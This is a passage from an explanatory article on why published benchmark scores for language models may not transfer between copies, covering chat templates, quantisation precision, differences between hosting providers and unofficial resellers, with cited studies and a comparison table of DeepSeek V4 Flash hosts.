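A published score for an open-weight model may not apply to every copy, because whoever runs the model chooses the chat template, numerical precision and software. The small models in Elkins and Chun's paper have names in the style of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Their chart marks Qwen3 8B as a reduced-precision version, but the paper's list of models doesn't give the precision of the others. Precision may therefore also differ between the groups.

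In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested downloadable model files on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks. Two popular files of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had no chat template, so the software used a generic one, and the model often continued past its answers into invented conversation turns. With the correct template, one file's score rose from 16 tasks to 98 and the other's from 18 to 101. A tester who missed this would have badly underestimated the model.

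Using a chat template does not always help. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the template lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually substantially. A template can also change after a model's release, so two people who downloaded the same model at different times may send it different input. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a guide from the developers of the model-serving software vLLM, recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with templates newer than a particular update.

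A model file may also lack the rule for splitting text before tokenisation. All 12 files of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B that Patodiya tested lacked it, which changed 6% to 8% of the prompt tokens. Even the full-precision file solved only 16 of the 164 tasks. But the missing rule may not be the cause of the low score, because files of the 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same library also lacked it and worked.

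### Reduced precision

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Qwen3-8B, for example, takes up about 15 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits. Four bits allow 16 different values, and two bits allow only four. The software divides the weights into blocks, each with its own scale. If a two-bit block can hold only −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, a weight of 0.18 becomes 0.1.

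In August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library, 291 of them quantised. Seven files solved at most 6 of the 164 tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters, and they made up 15% of such files. Two were versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which Elkins and Chun also audited. These failures show why testers should report a model's precision, although nothing suggests that the audit used either file.

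Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, and the stored weights matched exactly, so the files were not corrupted. The models failed because of how their weights had been rounded. Calibration uses sample text to find which weights matter most and rounds those more carefully. It raised the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 0 to as many as 113 tasks, compared with 132 for the library's 4-bit version. The 1.5-billion-parameter version still worked after the same uncalibrated rounding, so the number of bits alone does not predict failure.

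Milder quantisation seems to do little harm to robustness. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested 63 model versions on 15 kinds of input edit, including typos, emoji, slang and repeated words. On edited trivia questions, 4-bit versions of Llama 3 8B stayed close to the accuracy of the full-precision model. Versions with 2 or 3 bits generally did worse.

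Ayadi and colleagues also say that quantisation makes models more robust. They base this mainly on how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones, not on higher accuracy. They also compare models that use the same amount of memory, such as a 4-bit model with 32 billion parameters and a 16-bit model with 8 billion, so the extra parameters could explain much of the quantised model's advantage. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) likewise found that quantised programming models could be more robust than the originals, but some of its evidence comes from disturbing the weights rather than the input.

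*Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that compressing a model flips some of its answers even when accuracy barely changes. A tester who compares reworded prompts on a 4-bit model with original prompts on the 16-bit version would mistake those flips for effects of the wording.

### Different hosts

Many people use large open-weight models through a hosting company because they don't have the hardware to run them. In late 2025, Li and colleagues found 23 companies offering the DeepSeek V3 and R1 family. The hosts differed in speed, maximum input length and error handling, but the study did not measure the quality of their answers.

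Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared DeepSeek's own service with six other hosts of its V4 Flash model in August 2026. In one test, they asked each host to choose a digit at random from a short list, using 12 prompts with 50 requests each. They then measured how far the choices differed from the probabilities given by DeepSeek's service, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

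divergence = Σ Q(digit) × log[Q(digit) / P(digit)]

P is the official service's distribution and Q is the host's. If the official service chose each of two digits half the time and a host chose them 80% and 20% of the time, the divergence would be 0.19. The table also shows results on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer.

| Host | Divergence | Tasks passed | Tasks ended by timeouts or other errors |
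|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | 0.00 | 48 (53.9%) | 22 |
| Ark | 0.16 | 53 (59.6%) | 14 |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 52 (58.4%) | 22 |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 46 (51.7%) | 23 |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 45 (50.6%) | 26 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 38 (42.7%) | 32 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 33 (37.1%) | 48 |

All six hosts differed significantly from the official service in their choice of digits, but the hosts that diverged more did not tend to have lower pass rates. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, ranged only from 69.7% to 74.7%, with overlapping margins of error.

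Much of the variation between hosts on Terminal-Bench came from errors, mostly timeouts at DigitalOcean. Of the 41 tasks that ended there without an error, the model passed 33, the highest share of any host. That share is high partly because longer tasks timed out more often and so were excluded. Still, DigitalOcean's low overall score is weak evidence that its copy of the model gave worse answers.

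The cause of the different digit choices is also unclear. DeepInfra, the only host that declared reduced precision, had the smallest divergence of the six. *DiFR* (2025) found that hosts of Llama 3.1 8B also diverged by different amounts from a 16-bit reference, and noted that heavy quantisation or a harmless difference in chat template could be responsible.

Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, also found that the model's performance varied among hosts, and it published a test that lets users compare them (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*). All these comparisons used fixed prompts, so they don't show whether rewording lowers performance more on one host than on another.

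### What testers can do with the weights

Testers who have a model's weights can read its probabilities, keep a fixed version, and change one part of the setup at a time. Patodiya used this last method to separate the effect of rounding from those of the template and the software.

Patodiya reproduced all 225 answers from 15 files, character for character, on a second computer with the same type of GPU and the same software. The five rebuilt files also failed on an Apple computer, but with different text.

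If the training data are public too, testers can look for the source of a failure, as Murray and colleagues did for Tülu 3.

A company can change a closed model, or the hidden instructions and software around it, without telling users. If accuracy on reworded questions falls between March and June, an outside tester may not be able to rerun the March version to find out why. Results can also depend on how people access the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* found accuracy gaps between closed models' programming interfaces and their chat websites. Results were similar across three accounts with each provider, so account differences probably don't explain the gaps.

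Resellers add another uncertainty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial services that claim to sell access to closed models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's. The paper used a test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that compares samples of text from two services. The test can detect a difference without access to the weights, but it can't identify the cause.
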